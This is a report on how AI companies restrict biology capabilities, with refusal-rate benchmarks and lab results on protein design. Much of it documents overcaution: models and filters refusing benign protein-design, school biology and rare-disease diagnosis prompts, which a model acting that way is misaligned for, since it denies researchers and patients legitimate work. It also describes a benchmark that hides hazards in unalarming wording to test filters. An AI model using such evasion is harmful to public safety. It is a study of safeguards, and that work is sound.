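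By November OpenAI had divided access into two tiers. Rosalind Discovery, the more restricted tier, covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing biological data, writing code and planning experiments. It uses the 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes the newest model. Users approved for Discovery need a further review to get access to Research. OpenAI does not mention designing molecules or proteins in its short description of Discovery, so a drug designer may well need the higher tier.

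The restriction on Discovery looks like a safety measure rather than a way to charge more for Research. On 10 October, both cost $5 per million tokens (words or parts of words) a customer sent and $25 per million the model produced, according to *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The newer GPT-6 model in the Research tier has different rates.

OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), its safety report on that newer model, on 30 October. OpenAI had replaced the June tests of protein binding and DNA design with tests much closer to the design of a virus. The new tests included one on the assembly of gene-therapy viruses, the skill that Anthropic had singled out as a warning, and one on how coronaviruses enter cells.

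OpenAI also became more selective. In September it had said that all eligible organisations would continue to get the latest Rosalind models. In November it was offering the GPT-6 version to "a limited set of approved Research organizations", which excluded organisations with only Discovery approval. OpenAI could argue that those organisations were not eligible for that model, but a customer who read the September promise would reasonably have expected access to it.

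### Who still cannot get in

Independent researchers cannot get access to GPT-Rosalind. An applicant must have the authority to represent a verified organisation or, under the academic plan, lead a laboratory. OpenAI warns that buying a subscription does not give access to the model.

OpenAI has made it easier for small companies to apply. Since June it has offered an OpenAI-managed workspace to qualified organisations without an Enterprise account, so a start-up does not need a large contract first. The start-up still needs strong security, controls on insiders and someone to oversee safety. A large drug company has whole departments for this work, while in a start-up with four chemists, one of them would have to take it on. The requirements are sensible, since a thief would probably try the least protected customer first, but they favour companies that already have money.

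Access also depends on location, although OpenAI names no excluded countries in its rules for GPT-Rosalind. A university laboratory in Canada or Kenya cannot use the academic plan, so it would have to use its university's Enterprise agreement, if there is one, or apply as an organisation. OpenAI has also long left some countries, including China and Russia, off its list of supported locations, so a Chinese cancer laboratory is unlikely to get GPT-Rosalind, however harmless its research.

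A rejected researcher can still use OpenAI's general models with safeguards. Choosing a smaller model does not avoid them, because OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6, including the smallest and cheapest, as High for biological and chemical risk. Faculty and postdoctoral researchers in supported countries who have published in the past three years can also try *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, a separate OpenAI programme that offers ChatGPT but not GPT-Rosalind.

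Some of the surrounding software is open to everyone. OpenAI lets all users of Codex, its coding agent, install plugins that retrieve scientific evidence and analyse genetic sequencing data. Researchers can also use Rosalind Workbench, a workspace with tools for viewing sequences and protein structures, without access to the GPT-Rosalind model. This software may be most of what someone needs if their main task is cleaning up sequencing data, but it is much less useful to a chemist who wants advice on an unusual toxic compound.

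### Google's safety limits and commercial limits

Google DeepMind splits its biology work between Gemini, its general model, and specialist models for narrower scientific tasks. Researchers have faced mainly safety limits on Gemini and mainly commercial limits on the specialist models.

Google's usage policy bans people from using its generative AI to develop weapons, but lets the company make exceptions for scientific or educational purposes. The policy gives drug companies no way to apply for an exception. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, it said the model had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it added safeguards as a precaution. Google also kept what developers sent through the Gemini API for 55 days to check for abuse.

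In May 2024, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs introduced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. At first, outside scientists could use it only through a free website, for non-commercial work and with a short list of small molecules, so they could not test new drug candidates of their own. Six months later, Google released the code and let academics request the trained model, still only for non-commercial use.

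Pushmeet Kohli, who led Google DeepMind's science work, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. Google had also consulted biosecurity experts before the launch, but a ban on commercial use does little for biosecurity, because a dangerous academic could still qualify. A harmless drug company excluded by the ban could instead use AlphaFold 2, which Google had released for commercial use, or Boltz, an open rival from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

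Google's motives are harder to separate for AlphaProteo, a model that designs proteins to bind to target molecules. Google announced the model in September 2024 but did not release it, and said it was working with outside experts on sharing it in phases. Google may have held it back out of caution about biological risks, because the model is valuable to a company whose corporate group includes a drug-design business, or both.

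Google was much more open with TxGemma, a family of drug development models released in March 2025. Companies could download TxGemma and use it commercially to predict properties such as a compound's toxicity. Google cannot see what people do with a model running on their own computers, so it must have judged these predictions safe enough to release without monitoring. Anthropic's later block on toxicology could still be reasonable, because a general model can also guide an attacker through the next experiment. Google set all these terms in 2024 and 2025 and may apply different ones to its newer models.

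### The companies compared

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict content for the public and make exceptions for approved users. OpenAI puts more trust in its approval process. Users of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 faced no real-time blocking, while Anthropic kept some biology safeguards on for scientists in its Life Sciences Verification Program. Google's specialist models add a restriction based on whether the work is commercial.

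| Company and model | What it restricts | Who qualifies for fuller access | What it monitors | What a rejected researcher can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos | Content on Fable, and users of Mythos | Vetted life scientists, at first in US organisations | Traffic on both models, which it normally keeps for 30 days | Fable for programming and elementary biology, and Opus, with its own filters, for most research questions |
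| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Users, with refusals for weapons work | Approved organisations worldwide and approved laboratories at US universities | Use after the model has answered, and changes in the customer's security, users or purpose | General GPT models with their safeguards, plus the open plugins and Rosalind Workbench |
| Google, Gemini (2025 terms) | Content | No application route in the usage policy, though Google can make exceptions for science | Developers' prompts and the model's answers, which it kept for 55 days | Gemini with its safeguards |
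| Google, AlphaFold 3 (2024 terms) | Commercial use | Academics doing non-commercial research | Little once a user has downloaded the model | AlphaFold 2 or open rivals such as Boltz |

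## Tests of how often legitimate biology is refused

Scientists without special approval have to work with the public models. In 2026, several research groups measured how often those models refuse legitimate biology requests, and the results ranged from almost never to almost always. Much of that range comes from the questions the groups chose, since a model that explains how an enzyme works may refuse to help redesign one.

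### Requests to design proteins

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein design in May, before Fable 5 came out. It used 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set ask for the same kind of work, such as designing a binder and checking that it attaches to nothing else, but each names a different protein. The "benign" prompt names a human protein with no security concern, and the "borderline" prompt names a protein from a dangerous microbe, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The "dual-use" prompt names a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Because the task stays the same, any difference in refusals within a set should come from the protein.

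Weidener and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times, and a panel of three other AI models judged whether it had refused. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To see whether the models were refusing the right prompts, the researchers used Youden's J, the share of dual-use prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0, and a model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones scores 1.

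| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

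Raw refusal rate is a misleading measure of safety. Kimi had the highest rate but hardly distinguished a human protein from a toxin. Grok refused about half as many prompts as Opus 4.7 and separated the benign ones from the rest far better. Overall refusals rose from 75% to 91% between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but nearly all the new refusals were of benign prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use one.

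Refusal rates also varied by task. On human proteins, the four Claude models together refused 10% of requests to predict a structure, 34% of requests to design a binder and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Across all proteins, almost all their refusals cited safety policy in much the same form. Weidener and colleagues took this as a sign that a filter was applying a rule, rather than a model weighing each case.

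Youden's J also has a weakness, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. One of those prompts is a request for a binder against a bacterial toxin, which is also how someone might begin work on an antitoxin, so a model would have to refuse that work to get a perfect score.

Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with an openly harmful aim and no legitimate purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these. If they replace the dual-use prompts in the calculation, Gemini's score jumps from 0.13 to 0.92, close to the best of the 19. So Gemini was either careless or well judged, depending on whether the public should get help with research on dangerous proteins at all. (Three of the 19 models refused almost none of the openly harmful prompts, and no choice of score makes them look good.)

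### Routine tasks and concealed hazards

Drug companies increasingly use models as agents, which open files, run software and work through many steps. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents, in 16 combinations of model and agent software. Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks, adapting 61 "routine" ones from published research. One of these was to design peptides (short chains of amino acids) that bind to a cobra toxin, much as antivenom researchers do. The other 46 were fictional requests that looked like ordinary research but concealed a hazard in the attached data.

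Each combination attempted every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards, and Claude Opus models refused most often on both. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the concealed hazards.

That result is partly due to the test's design. The specialists kept alarming words out of the hazardous tasks, while the routine ones were full of terms like "pathogen". The comparison therefore tests filters where they are weakest and can't show how often they go wrong in ordinary use. It still reveals a security problem, since a competent attacker would avoid alarming words too.

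Combinations that refused more routine work also refused more hazards, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to the surface wording of requests. If so, a stricter filter of this kind will catch a few more hazards and block a lot more research.

They also counted blocks by the provider's filter separately from refusals by the model. With GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. When they asked agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. The gain is small, and it rests on few runs because the filters blocked so many requests before the models could assess them.

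Some of the routine tasks carry risk, and Wintermute and colleagues don't claim that an ideal agent would accept all 61. They use scientific journals as their standard. Journals had already published work of this kind, so a company that refuses it is stricter than the journals were.

### Questions sorted by danger

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tried to settle in advance which questions a model should refuse. Fifteen specialists wrote the 542 prompts. Marshall and colleagues think models should refuse to answer 249 of these for nearly everyone, because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 cover dual-use research that only vetted scientists should get help with. The remaining 144 are harmless, although many touch on risky subjects, and models should always answer them.

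The team gave each prompt to 52 models, ten times per model. Unless the provider's filter blocked the request, three AI graders decided whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% on the 398 prompts that models should refuse when they come from the general public. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 refused about 24% of the harmless prompts and Opus 4.7 about 21%, mostly on subjects close to the dangerous ones.

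GPT-5.5 refused 58% of benign protein-design requests in RefusalBench, but only about 2% or fewer of the harmless prompts here. The difference in prompts helps explain the gap, since those here tend to be shorter and more conceptual. OpenAI could fairly say that its model rarely refuses harmless biology, but that may not match a protein designer's experience.

Kimi K2.6 refused over 90% of benign protein-design requests but fewer than 30% of the prompts that models are supposed to refuse in BioTIER. Differences between the two sets of prompts may explain this odd result, or the service that hosted the model may have added its own filter.

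A model can also get a high BioTIER score while refusing questions that matter to medicine. The 149 dual-use prompts cover techniques that vaccine developers need, such as measuring how much virus a sample contains. Marshall and colleagues count a public model's refusal of these prompts as correct because they assume that real scientists have another means of access, but few scientists had one in May 2026.

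The team retested four models on 2 July and found that three had changed within weeks. On the prompts they should refuse, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67% to 52% and Grok 4.20's from 80% to 68%. Only Claude Opus 4.8 held steady, at 95%. A published refusal rate can therefore go out of date even when the model's name stays the same. Gemini's change is encouraging because it still answered almost as many harmless prompts as before, which shows that a model can filter dangerous questions more strictly without obstructing honest users much.

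The most permissive model, however, answered 95% of the BioTIER prompts that models are meant to refuse, which limits how much any one company's filter can protect the public. Marshall and colleagues did not check whether those answers were accurate or usable, so they measured access to information and not the harm it could do.

### Which safeguard does the blocking

A firm that builds a biology assistant on someone else's model may add its own filter. When the assistant refuses a dangerous request, the firm may credit that filter even though the model's provider had already blocked the request. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) worked out how to divide the credit between the firm's filter and the provider's safeguards.

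For each request, let P be 1 if the provider blocks it and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if the added filter blocks a request that reaches it and 0 if not. The user is blocked when P + (1 − P)D equals 1. Mahato measures selectivity as the share of dual-use requests blocked minus the share of benign requests blocked, which is again Youden's J. Selectivity is exactly the sum of a part from the provider and a part from the added filter.

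Mahato tested three added filters on each of two models, using the prompts from RefusalBench. The target was to separate dual-use from benign prompts while blocking no more than 20% of ordinary laboratory questions. Two of the six pairings met it, both with Claude Opus 4.5. But Anthropic's own safeguards had already blocked all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the 47 benign ones, a gap of 55 percentage points between the two blocking rates. One of the two added filters didn't change this gap, and the other narrowed it slightly by blocking two more benign prompts.

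The two pairings blocked 0% and 3.7% of the ordinary laboratory questions, and accuracy on those questions did not change. The same model therefore refused nearly half of the harmless protein-design requests but almost none of the laboratory questions. GPT-5.5 showed a similar gap between the two other benchmarks.

A firm that adds its own filter cannot undo the provider's blocks, so its refusal rate can't fall below the provider's. On a separate set of legitimate biology questions, Anthropic's safeguards blocked 33% on Opus 4.8 and 32% on Sonnet 4.6, while Google's and OpenAI's blocked none on the models Mahato tested. A firm that could tolerate blocks on only 20% of such questions would have to choose a model other than those two from Anthropic.

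Mahato wanted to weigh usefulness against risk, but risk was much harder to measure. Testing whether a filter removes dangerous content requires checking what remains in the answer. Mahato tested AI models as checkers, and when they scored everything at once, they correctly identified the direction of a deliberate edit only 36% to 59% of the time, below the required 90%. The paper therefore does not claim that any of these safeguards reduced biological risk.

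### Fable 5 in its first weeks

News outlets began covering over-blocking, previously a subject of research papers, when Fable 5 launched in June 2026. The Verge tested the model on school biology and found that it would not define mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. AIChief's *Claude Fable Dodges the Powerhouse of the Cell*, which summarises The Verge's report, lists other questions that Fable passed to Opus 4.8, including how mRNA vaccines work, what causes hay fever and how asthma medicine works. Fable did answer "what is cancer" and "what is DNA". Opus usually gave correct answers to the questions Fable passed on.

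Anthropic spokesperson Paruul Maheshwary told The Verge that the company had made the safeguards "overly conservative" so that customers could use the model sooner, and that it was working to reduce false positives.

Professional testers also encountered refusals. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, saw it refuse about 35% of all the tasks.

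The fullest independent account is *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Fable 5 in July, giving eight sets of medical questions to it, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5. They scored every answer against a fixed key and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Question set | Questions | Fable 5 refused | Fable 5 correct, when it answered | Best of the other three models |
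|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA, research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA, specialist exams | 2,450 | 12.4% | 66.1% | 54.6% |
| RareBench, rare-disease diagnosis | 1,122 | 99.4% | Too few answers to score | 27.7% |
| MedXpertQA with images | 400 | 8.0% | 80.2% | 67.2% |
| PathVQA, tissue images | 171 | 41.5% | 29.3% | 21.6% |
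| VQA-RAD, medical scans | 179 | 0% | 45.8% | 41.9% |
| SLAKE, medical scans | 250 | 0% | 49.2% | 47.0% |

Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable was limited by its refusals, not its ability. That is probably right, although the table compares Fable on the questions it answered with the other models on nearly all of them. If Fable had refused the hard questions, its score would overstate its ability. On the licensing exam, however, it seems to have refused easy ones, since all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable refused or got wrong. This overlap was much smaller on the research abstracts and specialist exams, so the comparison is less reliable there.

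The rare-disease result is the most worrying for medicine. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. Fable refused 1,115 of 1,122 prompts, while the other models refused none. Okonkwo and colleagues reran the refused cases without the opening line that cast the model as a specialist's assistant, and Fable still refused 1,011. It ranked the correct disease first in 39% of the 104 cases it then answered, but those cases were not a representative sample, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of its overall accuracy.

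The disease was the best clue to whether Fable would refuse a case. It refused 99.7% of cases in a collection made up largely of severe inherited metabolic disorders, such as phenylketonuria, and 48.8% in another, where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. (The paper gives these as rates under the original prompt, but they add up to the total for the second attempt.) Fable didn't always treat the same disease the same way, though. It answered two cases of Marfan syndrome and refused a third from the same collection.

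Preclinical questions, which cover subjects like physiology and pharmacology, made up 92% of the licensing exam questions Fable refused but only 45% of those it answered. A medical student revising basic science would have had far more questions refused than one practising how to treat patients.

Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell which safeguard was responsible. Either Anthropic's biology classifier was blocking material far from what it was meant to catch, or Fable had another safeguard that the company had not described. The classifier is the more likely cause, given how broad Anthropic had made it at launch, though it is odd that it would let through more than 80% of a medical exam and almost nothing on rare diseases.

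Anthropic had said that Opus 4.8 would answer blocked questions, but in this study it never did. All 1,945 refusals were labelled as coming from Fable, and most of those the team examined contained no text. Agents' Last Exam did report Fable handing over to Opus, so the outcome probably depended on how a user connected to the model. A drug company running its own software could have received no answer to a question that got a decent answer in the chat app.

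All these tests of Fable predate the retrained classifier of 7 August. Anthropic meant the new classifier to allow questions like The Verge's, and it should also block fewer requests for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. The July percentages are therefore not a reliable description of Fable 5 after that date.

### From a refused prompt to a delayed drug

A refused prompt does not necessarily delay a drug, because a chemist who is blocked can ask another company's model, run a specialised program or ask a colleague, and may lose ten minutes. Since August, Fable has passed blocked questions to Opus 5, and DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 does not pass biology questions on to a weaker model. For many users, then, a block means losing the difference in ability between two strong models.

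These studies counted refusals on prompts selected for the tests, which don't represent what drug researchers ask in a normal week. To estimate how much blocked requests delay drug research, someone would have to follow real projects and record how often a block stopped the work, how long the team took to get around it, and whether anything else was holding the project up at the time.

Even a low refusal rate can be a problem for companies that automate their research, because a refusal at any step can stop a run. If an agent has to complete ten steps and the model refuses each with a probability of 10%, the agent will finish only about 35% of its runs (0.9 to the tenth power). This calculation treats refusals as independent, but real refusals cluster, so one project may finish without a refusal while another is refused at every step. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of agents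 using protein-design tools, in which three of six leading models refused every task.

### Why a good filter blocks mostly honest people

Even a very accurate classifier will block far more honest users than dangerous ones, because dangerous users are so rare. The figures here are illustrative and don't come from any company.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 biology requests, 10 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block about 10 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so only about one in a thousand blocked requests would be harmful. Cutting false positives by 85% would be a great improvement, but the classifier would still block about 1,500 legitimate requests, or about 150 for every harmful one.

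The filter can still be justified at this ratio. If each wrongful block wastes ten minutes, 10,000 of them waste about 1,700 hours, and stopping a single attack would be well worth that loss. The filter is harder to defend if none of the ten harmful requests would have led to an attack, or if it repeatedly blocks the same few laboratories by mistake.

If professional scientists account for 1,200 of the 1,500 wrongful blocks, and the company vets them and stops blocking them, 300 wrongful blocks would remain.

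| Illustrative case | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests answered | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | About 10 | About 0 | About 10,000 |
| False positives cut by 85% | About 10 | About 0 | About 1,500 |
| Scientists also vetted, no attacker admitted | About 10 | About 0 | About 300 |
| Scientists also vetted, one attacker admitted | About 9 | About 1 | About 300 |

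Vetting lets 1,200 legitimate requests go through, which doesn't weaken security if nobody dangerous passes. If one disloyal scientist passes, the company also gives one harmful answer. Whether the 1,200 legitimate answers justify the harmful one depends almost entirely on what that scientist could do with it.

Before any checks, the odds that a request is harmful are about 1 in 100,000. If the improved classifier blocks the request, the odds rise to about 1 in 150. Suppose honest scientists are 100 times as likely as attackers to pass the vetting. Among the people admitted, the odds that a request is harmful fall to about 1 in 10 million, or about 1 in 15,000 if the classifier flags it. A company could reasonably let such a flagged request through and have someone review it later.

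The 99% figure is generous, though, because no combination in the test by Wintermute and colleagues refused more than 62% of the concealed hazards. Multiplying the odds also requires that fooling the classifier and passing the vetting be unrelated, but a trained biologist at a real laboratory would be unusually good at both. The two checks together would therefore protect against that person much less than the multiplied odds indicate.

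## Laboratory evidence of what the strongest models add to drug discovery

A safety limit deprives drug research only of the restricted model's advantage over whatever researchers use instead. An impressive result from a restricted model does not show how large that advantage is, because a public model might have done nearly as well. In August 2026 Anthropic published laboratory results for a restricted and a public model working on the same task, and the restricted one did only slightly better.

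### Mythos Preview against Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes an effort to design small protein binders called minibinders. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8, which was generally available, and Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model that it had not released to the public. It asked for 30 original designs per target. The models chose where on each target the protein should bind, ran specialised design programs, improved the results over several rounds and picked the final candidates. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested whether they bound.

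Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and the models produced at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because its protein clumped and gave inconclusive results. Most of the designs came from three runs under different conditions. The computing budget is measured in hours on an Nvidia H100, a chip used for AI.

| Model | Reported targets | Time allowed | Computing budget | Hit rate |
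|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 13, all at once | 48 hours in total | Up to 12,500 hours in total | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview | 13, all at once | 48 hours in total | Up to 12,500 hours in total | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 15, one at a time | 24 hours per target | Up to 2,500 hours per target | 35.1% |

Only the first two runs compare the models fairly. In those runs, Mythos Preview's success rate was about four percentage points higher than Opus's, and both exceeded the 10% to 15% that Anthropic calls typical. To get ten binders at these rates, a researcher would have to make and test about 37 designs from Mythos Preview, 44 from Opus, or 80 at a typical rate of 12.5%. A researcher who lost access to Mythos Preview and used Opus instead would therefore need to test about seven more proteins.

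Even that gap could be chance. If each model submitted 30 designs for each of the 13 targets, Mythos Preview produced about 104 binders out of 390 designs and Opus about 88. If every design is treated as independent, a rough 95% range for the true difference runs from 2 points in favour of Opus to 10 points in favour of Mythos Preview. The uncertainty is probably greater, because designs for the same target often resemble each other and each model had only one such session.

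The 35.1% hit rate is the figure most likely to mislead, because Mythos Preview had more than twice as much computing per target in that run (a full day for each) and two extra targets. The same model's hit rate rose by about eight points, twice the gap between Mythos and Opus. A protein designer who has only Opus might gain more from a bigger computing budget than from access to Mythos.

Only Opus designed working binders for TNF-alpha, an immune signal that triggers inflammation. The arthritis drug Humira works by blocking it. TNF-alpha is a hard target because a binder has to fit into a groove between two proteins. Both models tried it alongside other targets and in a session of its own. Some of Opus's binders also bound the monkey and mouse versions of the protein, which would make animal studies easier. Anthropic does not know why Opus, the weaker model, did better on this target.

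Neither model produced a confirmed binder for maltose-binding protein, a large, flexible bacterial protein with a smooth surface, although one of the 90 designs gave a weak signal.

Anthropic described designing a strong binder as "just the first step" towards a drug-like molecule, and noted that minibinders are not a standard type of medicine. A useful drug must also reach the right tissue, last long enough to work and avoid harming the patient. The laboratories did not test any of these properties in people or animals.

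### How much of the result came from Claude

Claude relied on specialised programs for much of the work. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, pointed out that Claude coordinated tools that protein designers already used every day, including RFdiffusion3 and ProteinMPNN. He thought a good laboratory could have done the same work a couple of years earlier, but he was impressed that someone without years of training might now be able to do it.

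Anthropic's human experts also contributed, giving the models about 30,000 tokens of instructions on which tools to use, how to filter designs and what tends to go wrong. Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, compared the amount of material to a PhD thesis. Such detailed instructions may have narrowed the gap between the models, since the weaker one did not have to work out the method itself.

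Wilke was also unsure why Claude had done better than people using the same tools. When Mythos Preview worked only on RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, 40% of its designs bound, compared with 3.7% of entrants' designs in an Adaptyv competition. Wilke suggested that Claude might have used newer tools than the entrants, learned from the literature which methods suited each target, or been lucky.

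Anthropic tried to guard against copying by including two newer targets and requiring original designs. But it left both out of the runs that compared Mythos with Opus, so that comparison used only well-studied proteins. Anthropic calculated the typical rate of 10% to 15% from Proteinbase, a public collection of designs that other people made for various targets with various tools, so it isn't a control group.

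The tools are public, so researchers without Mythos can still use them. In pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect*, Ramy Farid, who runs the drug-design software company Schrödinger, said the algorithms in AI drug discovery "are all open source and the same". He has a commercial reason to play down a rival's model, but the August campaign supports his claim for protein design.

The limit sets drug research back further if the public model refuses the work, as Opus 4.7 did with most benign protein-design requests in tests by Weidener and colleagues. Opus 4.8 might refuse similar requests from designers outside Anthropic, despite its results in Anthropic's own campaign. Those designers would then have to run the specialised tools by hand, and the loss would be closer to the difference between 26.7% and the typical 10% to 15%, plus days or weeks of an expert's time.

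A lack of money can hinder drug research as much as a safeguard can. In *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its budget of up to $10,000 per target was more than the vast majority of protein designers had. It then had an internal research model rewrite the code of more than 30 open biology models, which made them about four times faster on average. If every tool in the August campaign sped up that much, the same computing would cost about $2,500 per target.

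Anthropic published the faster code, so researchers could benefit from a model they were not allowed to use. A company can share much of a restricted model's value this way, but only on problems it chooses to work on, so a chemist with an unusual compound still needs to ask the model directly.

Anthropic's later models designed better binders. Anthropic reported a hit rate of nearly 50% across 12 targets for Mythos 5.1. On three targets, the model's best designs bound ten times more tightly than the best competition entries, although for one of the three, a Nipah virus protein, an entry that attached to a different part of the protein did about as well. Anthropic gave no Opus result from the same campaign, so we can't tell from the hit rate how much better Mythos was than the public model. In November, on a different 24-hour binder-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored only 2.5 points higher than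 Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off.

### GPT-Rosalind against GPT-5.5

OpenAI's tests in June give a second measure of the gap by comparing GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5, the general model behind it. The tests were written and computer-based, and did not involve making any molecules.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Rosalind's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | Predicting potency and toxicity, improving compounds, planning their synthesis | 27.5% | 25.1% | 2.4 |
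| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic and protein data | 21.6% | 20.4% | 1.2 |
| LifeSciBench | Research tasks from working scientists, judged by outside experts | 63.4% | 58.8% | 4.6 |
| Labwork Bench | Predicting how changes to a procedure affect an experiment | 63.2% | 55.8% | 7.4 |

Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 is smallest in the two areas where both models usually fail. Rosalind got nearly three quarters of the medicinal chemistry tasks wrong, so a chemist would have to check its work about as carefully as GPT-5.5's. On average, it used 31% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 on genetic data, but slightly more on LifeSciBench.

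Rosalind's largest lead over GPT-5.5 came in a test that OpenAI uses to measure weapons risk. Scientists wrote out laboratory procedures they had used, introduced realistic mistakes and asked the models to find and correct them. Rosalind solved 53.3% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 44.1%.

Researchers could make up part of that difference by paying for more computing. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of the general model that uses roughly ten times as much computing to answer, solved 49.6% of the same problems, closing about 60% of the gap without specialised biology training. OpenAI did not report how the Pro version did on the four tests of useful research.

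Both models were very poor at recognising a binder by reasoning alone. For each problem, OpenAI gave them five similar designs that a structure-prediction program had rated highly, only one of which bound. Within four attempts, Rosalind succeeded on 3.1% of the problems and GPT-5.5 on 0.4%. Neither model knew that there was exactly one binder, so picking one of the five was not the obvious strategy. A model can therefore run a successful protein-design campaign without knowing which design will work, as long as it can generate enough designs and a laboratory tests them.

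These scores, like Claude's, measure only what the models can do when they answer. Weidener and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 refused most benign protein-design requests, so the practical gap in protein design is much larger than four or five points.

OpenAI's October safety report on GPT-Rosalind-6 again covered medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research, but it left out Labwork Bench, the test of useful research on which the June model had improved most.

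### OpenAI's protein designs

On 24 November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that the models had worked out the three-dimensional shape of new proteins through reasoning and ordinary code. Claude had relied on specialised programs for that step.

GPT-6.2 designed minibinders for five targets, and the protein company Onava tested 322 of them. Thirty-five (10.9%) bound their targets. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 bound the immune protein IL-17A and only one bound TrkA. The average is therefore a poor guide to the success rate a researcher should expect for a new target.

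凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) compares the 10.9% success rate with the 19% reported in the original RFdiffusion paper. RFdiffusion is a specialised design model. OpenAI still used specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which designs to test. A researcher who only wanted binders would have done better with the specialised tools, which are free.

OpenAI's second experiment had much higher success rates because it started from antibodies that already worked. The models redesigned the loops that small antibodies use to bind their targets, and 128 of 182 new versions bound. They also rewrote parts of five antibody medicines, and 179 of 272 versions still bound their targets. Changing a known drug while keeping it working is easier than inventing one, but drug companies spend a lot of time improving antibodies they already have.

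The report also shows that OpenAI's newest internal model outperformed GPT-6.2, which the company sells, in a computer test of building a protein around a required structural feature. In that test, 43.7% of the internal model's designs met the standard, against 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, at least 16 percentage points behind the internal model. No access scheme would have closed that gap, because OpenAI had not offered the internal model to anyone outside the company. But nobody has confirmed the difference in a laboratory, and OpenAI warned that its models might have memorised some of the benchmark material.

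### The tenfold speed-up

Anthropic claimed at the launch of Mythos 5 that the model sped up parts of drug design tenfold. The company was describing its own protein designers' experience of one stage of the work, not the time taken to complete a drug programme.

The August campaign grew out of the same project and gives the best idea of what got faster. Anthropic recorded that the models spent up to 24 hours on the computer work for one target, or 48 hours for a whole set. It compared this with the days, and often weeks, that experts usually need to run the same kinds of tools, but no expert was timed on the same targets. Finishing in one day would be about a fourteenfold speed-up if an expert needed two weeks, and a threefold speed-up if an expert needed three days.

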